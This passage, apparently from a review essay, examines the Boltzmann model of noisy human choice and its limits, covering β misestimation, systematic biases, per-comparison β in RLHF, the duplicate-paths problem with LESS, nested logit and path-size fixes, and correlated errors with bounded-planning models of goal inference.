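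Overestimating β did more harm than underestimating it. If a person always chooses perfectly, the true reward function is among the best explanations at any β. But if the person makes a mistake, the probability of that mistake under the true reward function falls exponentially as the assumed β rises. A single trip by the 13-minute route has a probability of 4% at T = 1 and three in ten million at T = 0.2. An observer who assumes T = 0.2 would reject the correct travel times after a single such trip. Ghosal and colleagues therefore advise choosing a low value when β is uncertain.

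β also affects which questions are worth asking. In the simulations, demonstrations gave more information than comparisons when people were very rational but less when they were noisy, even when β was the same for both types of feedback. A noisy person choosing among all possible paths will often pick one that reveals little about the reward, whereas the robot can select two paths whose comparison is informative.

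Ghosal and colleagues also ran a study with seven people, who gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five reward functions. The demonstrations were harder to give because the controls were sometimes unreliable. The researchers fitted β on four of the reward functions and tested on the fifth. Fitting helped with demonstrations but made little difference for comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly. It helped most when the robot chose which kind of feedback to request. Seven people are too few to establish how large these gains are. The method also requires people to adopt a reward function on request, which is easier in a grid game than in everyday activities such as commuting.

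### When the errors are systematic

A fitted temperature can partly make up for errors that are not Boltzmann noise. Ghosal and colleagues simulated people with three biases. Fitting β improved the inferred rewards for people who undervalued the future and for people who attended mainly to the most intense moments, though knowing the exact bias often improved them much more. Fitting β did not help for people who overestimated the chance of good outcomes. One likely reason is that the best β for these optimists varied a lot between reward functions, so a value fitted on the calibration task did not transfer.

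Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated a wider range of biases. They changed one part of the equation for optimal planning at a time to produce biases such as short-sightedness, optimism, an illusion of control over chance events, and greater sensitivity to losses than to gains. They then had an observer infer which of 64 reward functions an agent was pursuing in small random environments.

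When the observer knew the agent's exact bias, most biases made inference easier. With enough data, every type of bias except the one based on losses and gains had at least one setting that revealed more about the reward function than perfect rationality did. Perfect planners can reveal less because they behave identically under many different rewards. A commuter who never errs takes the 10-minute route whether the alternative takes 11 minutes or an hour, but how often a noisy commuter takes the alternative shows how much worse it is.

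In a simulated driving task with four possible reward functions, a driver who planned seven steps ahead merged in much the same way under all of them, so the observer learned almost nothing about which one the driver had. A driver who planned only three steps ahead sometimes left the road to overtake, depending on how much speed mattered, so watching this driver removed about half of the observer's uncertainty.

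The observer lost this benefit when it assumed Boltzmann noise but the agent had some other bias. Its inferences could then be worse than the prior it held before seeing any behaviour. In one grid, an agent walks to a small reward nearby because it does not look far enough ahead to find a larger one. An observer who assumes Boltzmann noise concludes that the small reward is nearly as valuable as the large one.

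Chan and colleagues used a fixed β of 10 for this comparison. Given Ghosal and colleagues' findings on overestimating β, a lower or fitted value might have caused smaller errors. Chan and colleagues also found that the observer often did much better when it assumed the right type of bias, even with the wrong strength.

A related problem arises when people are still learning. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, prove that if we know only that someone's average loss per choice shrinks towards zero, we can learn which action is best but not how much worse the others are. Such a person may stop trying the other actions almost entirely. If the person instead remains a Boltzmann chooser with a known β, and their estimates of the rewards become accurate, we can eventually work out the differences between all the rewards from how often they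 choose each action.

### A temperature for each place

Lerner's proposal lets β depend on the state, so a path's probability is proportional to

exp(−Σ β(s) · cost(s))

where the sum runs over the states on the path. Only the product of β(s) and cost(s) matters, so the scale ambiguity now arises separately in every state. Lerner's solution is to observe several people who share a cost function but are careless in different places. This is not quite enough if β can be any function of the state, because we could double everyone's β in one place and halve the cost there. Lerner limits this freedom by making both β and the cost weighted sums of the same features.

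Oddly, the formula also makes a route more probable if the commuter is less careful on it. Suppose two routes both take 10 minutes, and β is 1 per minute on the first but 0.5 on the second, where the commuter is less careful. The times weighted by β are 10 and 5, so the second route is exp(5), or about 148, times as probable as the first, as if the commuter strongly preferred it. Letting β vary in the action-weighted model instead avoids this problem, because β(s) then affects only how well the agent chooses at s.

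The simulated agent in Lerner's small grid followed this formula exactly, and the fit recovered its parameters. Lerner also designed but did not complete a test using recordings of 88 people playing the cooking game Overcooked.

### A temperature for each comparison

The Boltzmann formula is also used in reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method for training language models. People choose the better of two responses, a reward model learns from these choices to score responses, and the language model learns to produce responses that score highly. The formula gives the probability of choosing the first response as 1/(1 + exp(−β(r₁ − r₂))), where r₁ and r₂ are the rewards of the first and second responses, usually with one β for all comparisons. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (Horter, Markham and colleagues, 2026) gives each comparison its own β. A second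 language model estimates the probability that a cognitive bias explains the person's choice, and β falls from near 1 towards 0 as that probability rises.

They tested the method on questions with known answers, designed to trigger biases such as anchoring, which is giving too much weight to the first piece of information. The human choices were simulated, with the biased answer usually marked as preferred. On the larger of two datasets, which covered 29 biases, the language model chose the correct answer this often after training:

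| Biased choices per correct choice | β = 1 throughout | β set by the judge |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 3 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 5 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

Before this training, the model chose correctly 42.4% of the time. With three biased choices per correct one, fixed values of β between 0.1 and 1 all did about equally badly because of the scale ambiguity. The reward model can offset a lower β by learning larger differences in reward, so it still favors the biased choices, which are the majority.

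When β varies between choices, one correct choice can outweigh several biased ones. With three biased choices and one correct choice, the correct answer gets the higher reward only if its β is more than three times that of the biased choices. With five biased choices, its β must be more than five times theirs, which may be why accuracy decreases from the top of the table to the bottom.

The method depends on the judge's accuracy. The trained model gained more than 80 percentage points over the model trained with a fixed β on the 21 biases that the judge identified with over 85% accuracy, but at most one point on the four where the judge was close to guessing. The researchers also used a small set of labelled examples to correct the judge's systematic errors. This correction would be harder for questions without a known answer.

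In this method, β no longer measures how noisily a person chooses, because it depends on which response the person chose. Suppose the correct response's reward is 2 higher than the biased one's, and the judge would set β to 0.9 if the person chose the correct response and 0.1 if they chose the biased one. The formula then gives the two choices probabilities of 0.86 and 0.45, which add up to 1.31 instead of 1. Horter and colleagues' method gives suspect choices less weight, and their results support it for simulated choices, but it is not a model of how people choose.

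## How sets of similar paths distort the predictions

A walker can pass a pillar on the left or on the right, and the two paths are equally good, so the Boltzmann model gives each a probability of 50%. Suppose the modeller adds two more paths on the right that barely differ from the one already there. All four are equally good, so each gets 25%. The chance that the walker goes left therefore falls from 50% to 25%, even though neither the walker nor the left-hand path has changed.

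The distortion comes from independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), the condition from which Luce derived exponential weights. Under IIA, the odds between the left path and the original right path stay at 1 to 1 whatever other paths are available. Adding the new paths therefore reduces the probability of both by the same proportion, even though anyone who takes a new path would probably have gone right without it.

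### Debreu's objection

The economist Gérard Debreu raised this problem in a 1960 review of Luce's book. *Debreu's choice model* (Blavatskyy, 2024) gives his original example as a choice between a Debussy quartet and Beethoven's eighth symphony, with the same symphony under a different conductor then added as a third option. Later writers replaced the music with transport. A traveller who is indifferent between a car and a blue bus takes each half the time. If a red bus that differs only in colour starts running, the car's share falls to one third under IIA. We would expect the car to keep its half and the two buses to split the rest.

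Gul, Natenzon and Pesendorfer (2014) call this the duplicates problem in *Random Choice as Behavioral Optimization*. In a version of their example, someone choosing between a bus and a train picks the bus 60% of the time, whichever of three colours the bus is. If colour doesn't matter, the train should keep its 40% share when all three buses run, leaving 20% for each bus. The train is then twice as popular as any single bus, even though each bus is more popular than the train when only those two are available. Luce's rule gives each option a fixed weight, so it can't produce both results, and it would cut the train's share to 18%.

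Pitis gives the example of a language model choosing among 11 equally good responses, ten of which are paraphrases of one another. The Boltzmann rule assigns the paraphrases a combined probability of 91% and the one distinct response 9%.

### Why paths are especially exposed

Similarity is harder to spot among paths than in a short list of buses, because paths can overlap to varying degrees. In *Discrete Choice Methods and Their Applications to Short Term Travel Decisions*, Ben-Akiva and Bierlaire restate the bus problem with three routes that take equally long. Two of them share a road except for a short stretch where it forks, and the third is separate. The logit model gives each route a one-third share, however short the fork is. As the fork shrinks, we would expect the shares to approach 50% for the separate route and 25% for each of the other two.

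The way a map stores roads can also create duplicate paths. Suppose one street has a single lane and another, equally quick, has two lanes for ten blocks. If the map stores each lane as its own link and drivers can change lanes freely between blocks, the second street has 2¹⁰, or 1,024, paths. The model then predicts that 99.9% of drivers will take the second street.

In open space, the number of similar paths nearly always varies from place to place. In *LESS is More*, Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020) point out that a robot arm has few alternatives close to a path that squeezes between two obstacles or runs near a joint limit, but many close to a path through the middle of the space.

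Near-copies add to the sum Z just as distinct paths of the same cost would, but they give the walker nothing new to choose.

### Dividing each weight by the density of similar paths

Bobu and colleagues propose a model called LESS, short for "Limiting Errors due to Similar Selections":

P(path) ∝ exp(−cost/T) / density(path)

A path's density measures how many paths resemble it. To calculate it, we describe each path by a list of features, such as its length and its distance from an obstacle. The similarity of two paths follows a bell curve, highest when their features are identical and falling towards zero as their features differ more. A path's density is the sum of its similarities to every path, including itself. If three paths have identical features and resemble nothing else, each has three times the density of an isolated path, so together they count as one option.

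LESS is based on Gul and colleagues' attribute rule, in which a person first picks an attribute, such as "bus", and then picks one of the options that have it. It uses degrees of similarity between paths instead of attributes that a path either has or lacks.

On a finite list of paths with different features, a very narrow bell curve makes each path similar only to itself, and a very wide one makes all paths equally similar. In both cases every path has the same density, so the predictions are the same as the Boltzmann model's. Bobu and colleagues set the width automatically, using the value that best fits a sample of paths.

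### A test with 80 people

To compare the two models, Bobu and colleagues recruited 80 people online, showed them a grid with an obstacle in the middle, and asked each person to pick one path from start to goal. The control group chose between two equally short paths, one on each side of the obstacle. The other group had two more paths on the right, with the same length and number of turns. Both groups also saw a longer path through the obstacle as an attention check, and the researchers excluded three people who failed the check.

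In the control group, 47.5% of people went left. From this, the Boltzmann model predicts that 23% will go left once the extra paths are available. LESS, with a density of 1 on the left and 3 on the right, predicts that the share will stay at 47.5%. Of the 37 people who saw the extra paths, 41% went left.

In a chi-square test, the observed counts differed significantly from the Boltzmann prediction (χ² = 6.27, p < 0.05) but not from the LESS prediction (χ² = 0.72, p = 0.4). With only 37 people, however, the 95% confidence interval for the share going left runs from about 26% to 57%. The test also ignores sampling error in the control figure of 47.5%, which comes from only 40 people. Allowing for sampling error in both groups raises the p-value for the Boltzmann prediction to about 0.08. The result favours LESS but needs to be replicated with a larger sample.

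People also preferred one of the three right-hand paths to the other two, which neither model predicts. Because the researchers assumed the densities of 1 and 3, the study tests whether people group similar paths, but not whether the density formula identifies the groups they use.

### Learning too little or too much from a demonstration

Density also affects what an observer infers from a path. Suppose a walker prefers one side of the pillar, where paths cost 2T less. With one path on each side, a single trip gives odds of exp(2), or about 7.4 to 1, that the walker prefers the side they took.

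If there are three near-identical paths on the right and the walker takes one of them, the Boltzmann odds for a right-hand preference are only 3.3 to 1. That path has a probability of 32% for someone who prefers the right, because the three paths split the probability of going right, and 10% for someone who prefers the left. If the walker goes left instead, the odds for a left-hand preference are 16.5 to 1. The observer therefore learns too little from a path in a crowded region and too much from an isolated one. Under LESS, the odds are 7.4 to 1 in both cases.

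These Boltzmann odds are wrong only if people group similar paths. For a walker who treats all four paths as separate options, going left is stronger evidence. Bobu and colleagues confirmed this in simulation. They generated 1,200 sets of demonstrations on a grid from each model, and inference was more accurate when the observer assumed the model that had produced the data.

With several demonstrations, the isolated ones dominate Boltzmann inference. In one simulated set, two paths from a fairly crowded region passed close to the lower of two obstacles, while the others, from a sparse region, kept away from both. The Boltzmann observer effectively ignored the two close paths and confidently concluded that the demonstrator wanted to avoid both obstacles. The LESS observer was uncertain whether the demonstrator cared about avoiding both or only the upper one. The Boltzmann conclusion happened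 to be correct, but if the two close paths had been the isolated ones, the observer would have been just as confident in the wrong answer.

### A robot arm and 12 users

Bobu and colleagues then asked 12 people to guide a seven-jointed robot arm carrying a coffee mug. The three tasks were to keep the mug close to the table, away from a laptop, and away from the user's body. The arm has too many possible paths to list, so the observer estimated Z from random samples of 10 to 1,000 paths. The researchers drew ten samples of each size and measured how much the inferred preferences changed from sample to sample.

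With one demonstration at a time, LESS gave more consistent results than the Boltzmann model on the laptop task for samples of 10, 30 and 100 paths. At 300 and 1,000 paths, the two models did equally well. LESS also had an overall advantage on the table task, but the third task showed no such pattern.

LESS was less consistent than the Boltzmann model when the observer combined all 12 demonstrations. Bobu and colleagues' explanation is that a few of the 12 are likely to be isolated, and these determine the Boltzmann result whichever sample of paths the observer draws. The test measured only consistency, so it doesn't show whether the Boltzmann results were also more accurate.

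### Nested logit

Transport researchers have dealt with overlapping routes since the 1970s. In nested logit, which Ben-Akiva proposed in 1973, the modeller sorts the options into groups. The traveller chooses a group according to its soft minimum cost, and then an option within it. Each stage has the exponential form, but the temperature within a group is lower than the temperature between groups. Let μ be the first temperature divided by the second. For Ben-Akiva and Bierlaire's three equally quick routes, with the two overlapping ones in a group, the separate route has a probability of

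1 / (1 + 2^μ)

At μ = 1 the temperatures are equal and the probability is the ordinary logit value of one third. It is 41% at μ = 0.5 and rises toward one half as μ approaches zero. With ten paraphrases in a group, the same formula gives Pitis's distinct response a probability of 24% at μ = 0.5, compared with 9% at μ = 1. In Bobu and colleagues' study, a μ of about 0.26 reproduces the observed 41%, so people seem to have treated the right-hand paths as mostly, but not entirely, one option.

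The two-level model of plans and movements that Zandonati and colleagues use for robots resembles nested logit, with each plan as a group. But the person with shaky hands had a higher temperature for movements than for plans, which nested logit does not allow.

Nested logit requires each route to belong to exactly one group, but on a street network a route may share its first mile with one set of routes and its last mile with another. Cross-nested logit lets a route belong to several groups, but requires much more computation. Duncan, Watling and colleagues (2020) note in *Path Size Logit Route Choice Models* that when researchers fitted cross-nested logit to data, it often reduced to the ordinary logit model.

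### Path-size corrections

A simpler remedy multiplies each route's weight by a "path size" between 0 and 1. To compute it, we divide each link's share of the route's length by the number of routes that use the link, then add up the results. A route that shares no links with other routes has a path size of 1.

Suppose each of the three routes takes 20 minutes, and the two overlapping ones share 18 of those minutes. The shared part makes up 90% of each overlapping route and is divided between two routes, so it adds 0.45 to each one's size. The unshared 10% adds 0.10, for a size of 0.55. The three exponential weights are equal, so the separate route has a probability of 1/(1 + 0.55 + 0.55), or 48%, and the other two have 26% each. If the overlap were only two minutes, the overlapping routes would each have a size of 0.95, and the separate route would have a probability of 34%.

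Duncan and colleagues report that corrections of this type are the most common in practice because they are quick to compute and easy to fit. The formula originally had no firm theoretical basis, but *The path size factor revisited* derives a version of it by simplifying nested logit.

The main weakness is that the results depend heavily on which routes the modeller lists. For example, the modeller might list two separate 20-minute routes, A and B, and a third that follows B for 18 minutes and then takes a two-hour detour. At T = 1 minute nobody takes the third route, but it still reduces B's size to 0.55 or less, which lowers B's probability from 50% to about 35%. LESS can avoid this if length is among its features, because the detour then makes the third route very unlike B.

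Duncan and colleagues count each overlapping route in proportion to its probability, so a route that hardly anyone takes has almost no effect. The probabilities and the path sizes then depend on each other, so the modeller has to solve for both together, as in a traffic equilibrium, where drivers' route choices and congestion depend on each other.

Overlap can sometimes make a route more attractive. Hoogendoorn-Lanser and Bovy (2007), in *Modeling Overlap in Multimodal Route Choice*, found that train travellers valued overlap negatively near home and near their destination but positively on the main train leg. They may value it there because a leg shared by several routes lets them change their plans on the way.

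### Changing the default instead

A defender of the Boltzmann model can reply that the list of paths and the default distribution over them are part of the model, and that the modeller chose them badly. If we give the left path a default probability of one half and each of the three right-hand paths one sixth, the walker goes left 50% of the time, as we wanted. LESS and path size are also Boltzmann models with adjusted defaults, proportional to one over the density in LESS and to the path size in the other.

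*A maximum entropy model of bounded rational decision-making with prior beliefs* similarly argues that adding a default to the logit formula avoids IIA. But if the default is fixed, the odds between two options still don't depend on the others, as Pitis's version of the axiom shows. Suppose roadworks close two of the three right-hand paths. The old default gives the left path one half and the remaining right path one sixth, so after rescaling, the walker goes left 75% of the time. The model now overpredicts the left path, which is the reverse of the original fault. To keep the answer at 50%, the modeller has to revise the default every time the list of paths changes.

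Matějka and McKay avoid this manual adjustment because their agent's default depends on prior beliefs. An agent who knows that two buses are always equally good learns about both by checking one, and treats them as a single option. A modeller applying this to paths would still have to specify which paths the agent believes are alike.

The reply therefore keeps the formula but requires the modeller to decide how finely to distinguish paths. In Bobu and colleagues' grid, the four short paths had the same length, so with length as the only feature, LESS would group them all together and predict 23% for the left, the same as the Boltzmann model. To get 47.5%, the modeller has to include the side of the obstacle as a feature, even if it has no effect on cost. In a further simulation, LESS still inferred preferences better than the Boltzmann model did when the observer did not know about two position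 features that affected similarity. But Bobu and colleagues accept that if people notice some feature that sets every path apart, their behaviour will approach the Boltzmann prediction.

Gul and colleagues argue that physical descriptions can't settle whether two options are duplicates, because buses of different colours are duplicates only for someone who doesn't care about colour. They instead define duplicates by choices: two options are duplicates if replacing one with the other never changes the probabilities of the remaining options. They prove that choices can identify the groups of duplicates uniquely, but only with a very rich set of options, including several that have each attribute and no other. A street network doesn't provide such a set, but an observer can still learn something from a road closure. If one of the three right-hand paths closes and the walker goes left no more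 often than before, the walker was probably treating the three as one.

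## Repeated mistakes and the difficulty of planning

The Boltzmann model also assumes that a mistake today is no evidence of a mistake tomorrow, and that the chance of a mistake depends only on how much reward it loses. People often violate both assumptions.

### Four days on the slower road

Suppose the commuter takes the 11-minute route every day from Monday to Thursday. An observer who knows the travel times, and knows that T is 1 minute, wants to predict Friday. A working week is one long path with five choices, so we can use the formula for an unfinished path. The probability of the next action, given everything so far, is the probability of the observed part with that action added, divided by the probability of the observed part alone:

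[exp(−(cost so far + step cost)/T) · Z(next state)/Z(start)] / [exp(−cost so far/T) · Z(current state)/Z(start)]

The cost so far and Z(start) cancel, which leaves exp(−step cost/T) · Z(next state)/Z(current state). This is the ordinary action probability, which doesn't depend on the history. The forecast for Friday is therefore the same as it was for Monday, 71% for the 10-minute route and 26% for the 11-minute one, even though the probability of taking the 11-minute route four days in a row was only 1 in 220 under the model.

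*The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (Laidlaw and Dragan, 2022) gives a similar example of someone who takes a longer walking route to work four days in a row. It argues that people tend to act the same way in the same situation, whether from bias, muscle memory or limited thinking time, so their errors are correlated.

The history does matter if the observer is unsure of T. If T is equally likely to be 1 or 5 minutes, four days on the 11-minute route raise the probability that it is 5 to 76%. But the 10-minute route is still the most likely on Friday, at 49% against 33% for the 11-minute route, because a lower-cost path is more probable at every temperature. To predict the 11-minute route, the observer would have to change the costs and conclude, perhaps wrongly, that the commuter prefers the slower road.

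Lima, Stanojevic and colleagues (2016) found in *Understanding individual routing behaviour* that drivers typically use only a few routes for a given trip and have a favourite, which is not the optimal route in 53% of cases. *Do People Use the Shortest Path?* (2015) reports that about two-thirds of drivers did not use the fastest route during a three-week study. Preferences for something other than speed could explain both findings, so neither proves that drivers' errors are linked.

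Laboratory experiments provide more direct evidence. In *Empirical Study of Effect of Dynamic Travel Time Information* (2020), drivers chose between two routes 20 times. One type of driver picked a route arbitrarily and took it all 20 times. If each choice were an independent draw between two equally good routes, this would happen about once in 500,000 sets of 20 choices. Even a driver with a 90% chance of taking a favourite route on each trial would take it all 20 times only 12% of the time. Other drivers kept switching, so the independence assumption may fit some people better than others.

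Some repeated mistakes come from ignorance. A commuter who has never tried the 10-minute route may not know that it is faster. Abdel Sadek and colleagues point out that Boltzmann rationality does not itself model learning or exploration.

A modeller can add repetition directly. *Investigating day-to-day route choices based on multi-scenario laboratory experiments. Part I* (2023) splits the decision into two steps. Travellers first either stay with their previous route or reconsider, and those who reconsider then choose by preference. The tendency to stay differs between routes, and a choice model with both steps reproduced the experimental results satisfactorily. A modeller can also include yesterday's route in the state and add a penalty for switching. This keeps the exponential form, but the model then gives four days on the same road no more weight than one.

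### A distribution over policies

Laidlaw and Dragan instead assume that a person settles on a policy and then follows it. Their Boltzmann policy distribution gives each policy the probability

P(policy) ∝ base(policy) · exp(β · expected return)

The expected return is the average total reward from following the policy, or the negative of its average total cost. The observer starts with this distribution and updates it by Bayes's rule after each action. Policies that often take the observed actions gain probability, and the observer forecasts the next action by averaging over all policies. Since the return depends on the whole policy, an action in one state can be evidence about what the person will do in another.

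The base distribution sets how common each policy would be if rewards didn't matter. Laidlaw and Dragan use a Dirichlet distribution, a standard distribution over sets of probabilities, with a parameter α. When α is small, most policies nearly always take the same action in a given state. When it is large, most policies choose almost at random. If we ignore rewards, someone who has taken one of three routes four days in a row will take it again with probability (4 + α)/(4 + 3α), which is 91% at α = 0.2, 71% at α = 1 and 41% at α = 10. The modeller therefore has to choose α as well as the temperature, and the forecast can depend heavily on α.

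The meaning of the temperature also depends on the length of the period being modelled. A habit of taking the 11-minute route adds one minute of travel on one day but 20 minutes over 20 days. At T = 1 minute, taking that route on all 20 days has a weight of exp(−20) relative to always taking the quickest. If such habits are common, the temperature has to be higher for longer periods.

Policies are much harder to list than paths. Laidlaw and Dragan train a neural network that takes the current state and a random vector and returns action probabilities, so that each vector stands for one policy. The training rewards high returns and penalises departures from the base distribution. They then draw 50,000 policies, simulate a game with each, and train a second network on these games to predict the next action from the history. The method requires the reward function but no human data.

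### Predicting people in two games

Laidlaw and Dragan tested the policy distribution on recordings of people playing Overcooked, a game in which two players cook and deliver soup. Each recording lasts about three minutes and has around 1,200 time steps. In all three kitchen layouts, the ordinary Boltzmann model predicted the players' actions no better than chance. The policy distribution predicted them nearly as well as behaviour cloning, which trains a network to copy human players, and it adapted within a single game.

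The comparison is hard to interpret because most of the recorded actions were "stay", which does nothing. There were nearly seven time steps per second, so many of these actions may reflect reaction time. A version of the policy distribution with no information about rewards also seemed to predict well, mostly because it kept predicting "stay". When Laidlaw and Dragan removed these actions, that version did poorly and the Boltzmann model improved, but the full policy distribution and behaviour cloning still predicted better than the Boltzmann model. The results therefore support modelling a person's actions as linked over time, but the finding that the Boltzmann model is no better than chance depends on including the "stay" actions.

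They also trained an artificial partner for the game with each model of people. Partners trained with the policy distribution worked better with a simulated human than those trained with the Boltzmann model. Surprisingly, giving the partner a memory of the human's earlier actions made little difference, though this may be because such partners are harder to train.

*AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein et al., 2025) later recorded five people building houses from a visible blueprint in the block-building game Minecraft, over 18 sessions. It compared several models by cross-entropy, the average negative logarithm of the probability that a model gave to the person's actual action, so lower is better. It also measured how quickly each model built houses by itself.

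| Model | Cross-entropy | House finished after 5 min | After 10 min |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approximate Boltzmann | 12.23 | 96% | 99% |
| Planning by tree search | 6.85 | 97% | 100% |
| Behaviour cloning | 1.89 | 17% | 41% |
| Tree search guided by cloning | 1.98 | 44% | 75% |
| People | – | 42% | 80% |

In natural logarithms, a cross-entropy of 12.23 corresponds to a typical probability of about 1 in 200,000 for the person's action. Guessing uniformly among the game's 20,000 or so actions would score about 9.9. A Boltzmann model with a very high temperature guesses nearly uniformly, so a higher temperature would have predicted better. The result counts against this version of the model, which was far too confident and built much too fast, but it doesn't show how well the model would do at the best temperature.

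Combining planning with imitation best matched both the people's actions and their pace. A network trained on human play supplies a starting preference among actions, and the search adjusts it towards higher reward. The default distribution plays a similar role in the model of costly deliberation, so we can keep that model and replace only its uniform default.

Laidlaw and colleagues also found that a cloning model with access to a player's earlier actions predicted better than one that saw only the current state. This is evidence against independence with a fixed temperature, but it may be because each player has habits or because the earlier actions indicate how skilled the player is.

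### Equal costs, unequal difficulty

The second assumption is that only cost affects the chance of an error. Suppose two mazes each have a shortest path of ten steps, but one is a plain corridor and the other has a dead-end branch at every step. Finding the way out of the second takes much more searching. If paths may not double back, the dead ends add nothing to Z, because no path through them reaches the exit. The Boltzmann model therefore makes the same prediction for both mazes, although people would make more mistakes in the second.

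*Vector-based Pedestrian Navigation in Cities* (Bongiorno, Zhou et al., 2021) found in GPS data from two US cities that pedestrians choose different paths when the start and destination are swapped. If cost is distance, the path-weighted model can't explain this, because a route has the same length, and so the same probability, in both directions. The action-weighted model can give the two directions different probabilities, as it did with the three paths from A to B. A model in which walkers favour streets that point towards the goal predicted the pedestrians' paths better than one that minimises distance with random errors. People also strayed further from the shortest path on longer trips, but this is weaker evidence against the Boltzmann model, which can predict it too.

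Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023), in *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, propose measuring how much an agent computes. In their model, an agent draws a budget from a distribution specific to that agent, searches for that many steps, and acts on whatever it has found. An observer infers the budgets and rewards together from the actions alone. For example, an agent might go to an orange star when the path to it is easy to find but settle for a blue one when that path is hard to find, even though the best path to the orange star is equally good in both cases. A small budget explains this without assuming that the agent's preferences changed.

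The method uses anytime algorithms, which improve their answer step by step and can stop at any point. A 20-step search produces the results for 1 to 19 steps along the way, so the observer can consider all those budgets with one search instead of running a separate search for each, which could be slow.

Jacob and colleagues first tested the method on simulated agents with budgets of 1, 2, 5, 10 and 20 steps in mazes with five exits. The method predicted 44% of the agents' next moves, compared with 20% for the Boltzmann model, and recovered the budgets almost perfectly. The temperatures fitted by the Boltzmann model did not differ significantly between agents. But the agents followed the new model exactly, so this test shows only that the method can work. The Boltzmann model's accuracy was also below the 25% expected from guessing among four directions, which suggests it had learned misleading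 rewards for the exits.

The gains on human data were much smaller. In one game, a speaker described a colour so that a listener could pick it out from three. The budget was the number of rounds of reasoning about what the listener would understand. When Jacob and colleagues fitted a separate distribution for each level of player skill, the budget model identified the speaker's colour 84.0% of the time and the Boltzmann model 83.9%. When they fitted one for each level of difficulty instead, the Boltzmann model did better, with 83.5% against the budget model's 82.7%.

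In chess, the budget model predicted 44.17% of moves, against 43.77% for a rival that varied how far players departed from typical human moves. (The rival was not a Boltzmann model.)

The inferred budgets were more informative than these accuracies suggest. In the colour game, only the hardest rounds seemed to require reasoning about the listener, and the weakest players seemed not to do it at all. In chess, the budgets rose with the player's rating, the opponent's rating and the time allowed per move. There is little reason to switch models just to predict the next move, but the budgets are useful for finding out how hard people are thinking.

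### Agents that plan a little, act and replan

An agent that doesn't plan far enough ahead may never reach its goal. In the path-weighted model, every allowed path ends at the goal, so a path that makes the goal unreachable has zero probability under that goal. An observer using this model then rules out the true goal, as Ramírez and Geffner's 2009 method did after a single wasted step.

*Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) models an agent that alternates between planning and acting. The agent draws a random limit on the number of states it will examine. It then searches for a plan, applying the exponential rule to the choice of which state to examine next rather than to the choice of action. The probability of choosing a state is proportional to exp(−estimated total cost/γ), where γ sets the randomness of the search.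 When the agent reaches the limit, it carries out the partial plan it has found, and it searches again only when that plan runs out or something unexpected happens.

As in the sampling method for open space, the observer keeps a collection of hypotheses, but each now has a goal and only a partial plan. The observer extends a plan only when it runs out, and so doesn't need to work out a complete policy for every goal in advance.

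One test environment is a maze in which an agent wants one of three coloured gems. Some gems are behind locked doors, and each key works only once. In one example, the agent uses its first key on the door nearest the blue gem instead of collecting two more keys first, so it can never reach the gem. The method still infers that the blue gem was the goal, because a short-sighted agent would make this mistake. In another, the agent starts off without a key it needs and has to go back for it. The method treats the return as evidence that the agent has just noticed the second door on the way to the blue gem. But under Boltzmann noise, undoing earlier moves is fairly probable whatever the goal, so turning back is weak evidence of the goal.

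In a pilot study, eight people watched ten such paths and judged the agent's goal as it moved. Their average judgements correlated at 0.89 with the replanning model and 0.51 with a Boltzmann model. Part of this gap may come from the Boltzmann model's temperature. That model used a reward of 1 for reaching the goal, a discount factor of 0.9 and β = 1. These settings made a step towards the goal at most about 1.2 times as probable as a reversible step away from it, so the simulated agent wandered almost at random.

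The researchers also tested both models on simulated paths in four environments. The table gives the share of problems in which the true goal ranked first after three-quarters of the path. The last column is for a Boltzmann model that was given in advance the states the agent would visit, so that it could concentrate its calculations there.

| Environment | Replanning | Boltzmann | Boltzmann with advance knowledge |
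|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi | 67% | 92% | 86% |
| Doors, keys and gems | 74% | 33% | 80% |
| Spelling with blocks | 91% | 56% | 96% |
| Attacks on computer servers | 87% | 5% | 100% |

The ordinary Boltzmann model did badly in the three larger environments, mainly because it could not finish its calculations. With advance knowledge, it ranked the true goal first more often than the replanning model in every environment, even though the replanning model had generated the suboptimal paths. However, it gave the true goal a much lower probability, averaging 45% with blocks, compared with 90% for replanning. A lower temperature would probably have narrowed that gap, so the clearest advantage of replanning in these tests is speed. With doors, keys and gems, replanning took an average of 0.86 seconds per step, compared with 154 seconds for the ordinary Boltzmann model.

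### Mistaken goals, plans and actions

In *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents Within a Bayesian Theory*, Alanqary, Lin and colleagues (2021) extend the replanning model to three sources of error. An agent may briefly confuse its goal with a similar one, plan too short a distance ahead, or carry out an action it didn't intend. They compare this model with a Boltzmann model whose temperature they fitted to people's judgements, which is a fairer test than the one in the pilot study.

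In the first experiment, 18 people watched 16 paths through mazes with keys and gems. In one, the agent unlocked a door on the way to the red gem and so used up a key it would need later. People recognised at that moment that the agent wanted the red gem, even though the gem was now out of reach. The Boltzmann model instead assigned more probability to the yellow gem, the only one the agent could reach without a key. Over all 16 paths, the full model's inferences correlated at 0.87 with people's average judgements, higher than any alternative model's.

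In the second experiment, 27 people watched an agent spell words with blocks. When it stacked "paer", they correctly guessed that it was trying to spell "pear". The Boltzmann model rated "reap" as more likely, because it takes fewer moves to reach from there. The full model's overall correlation was 0.86, again the highest.

The Boltzmann model matched people slightly better than the full model did when the agent in the maze took a few wrong steps and corrected them. It also did well on short-sighted plans in the block experiment, probably because the agent had to undo only one or two moves. Noise in single actions adequately explains small mistakes that the agent soon corrects, but it can't explain a long detour or a permanent failure.

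These experiments test only how people interpret mistakes. Alanqary and colleagues designed the paths to contain particular errors, so the results don't measure how common those errors are. The more recent *A computational framework for understanding embodied plans* (2026) also studies interpretation. Its 60 participants inferred an agent's goals and actions as it moved blocks, and a model of embodied planning had a correlation of 0.88 with their answers, better than the alternatives tested.

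### Reasons to keep the simple model

The Boltzmann model has one parameter once the costs are known. The replanning model has two parameters for the search limit and one for the randomness of the search, and it also requires a rule for estimating the remaining distance. Its extended version adds error rates for goals and actions. Researchers still often choose the simpler Boltzmann model. *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind* (2025), for example, infers agents' goals and beliefs using the action-weighted rule with a single β.

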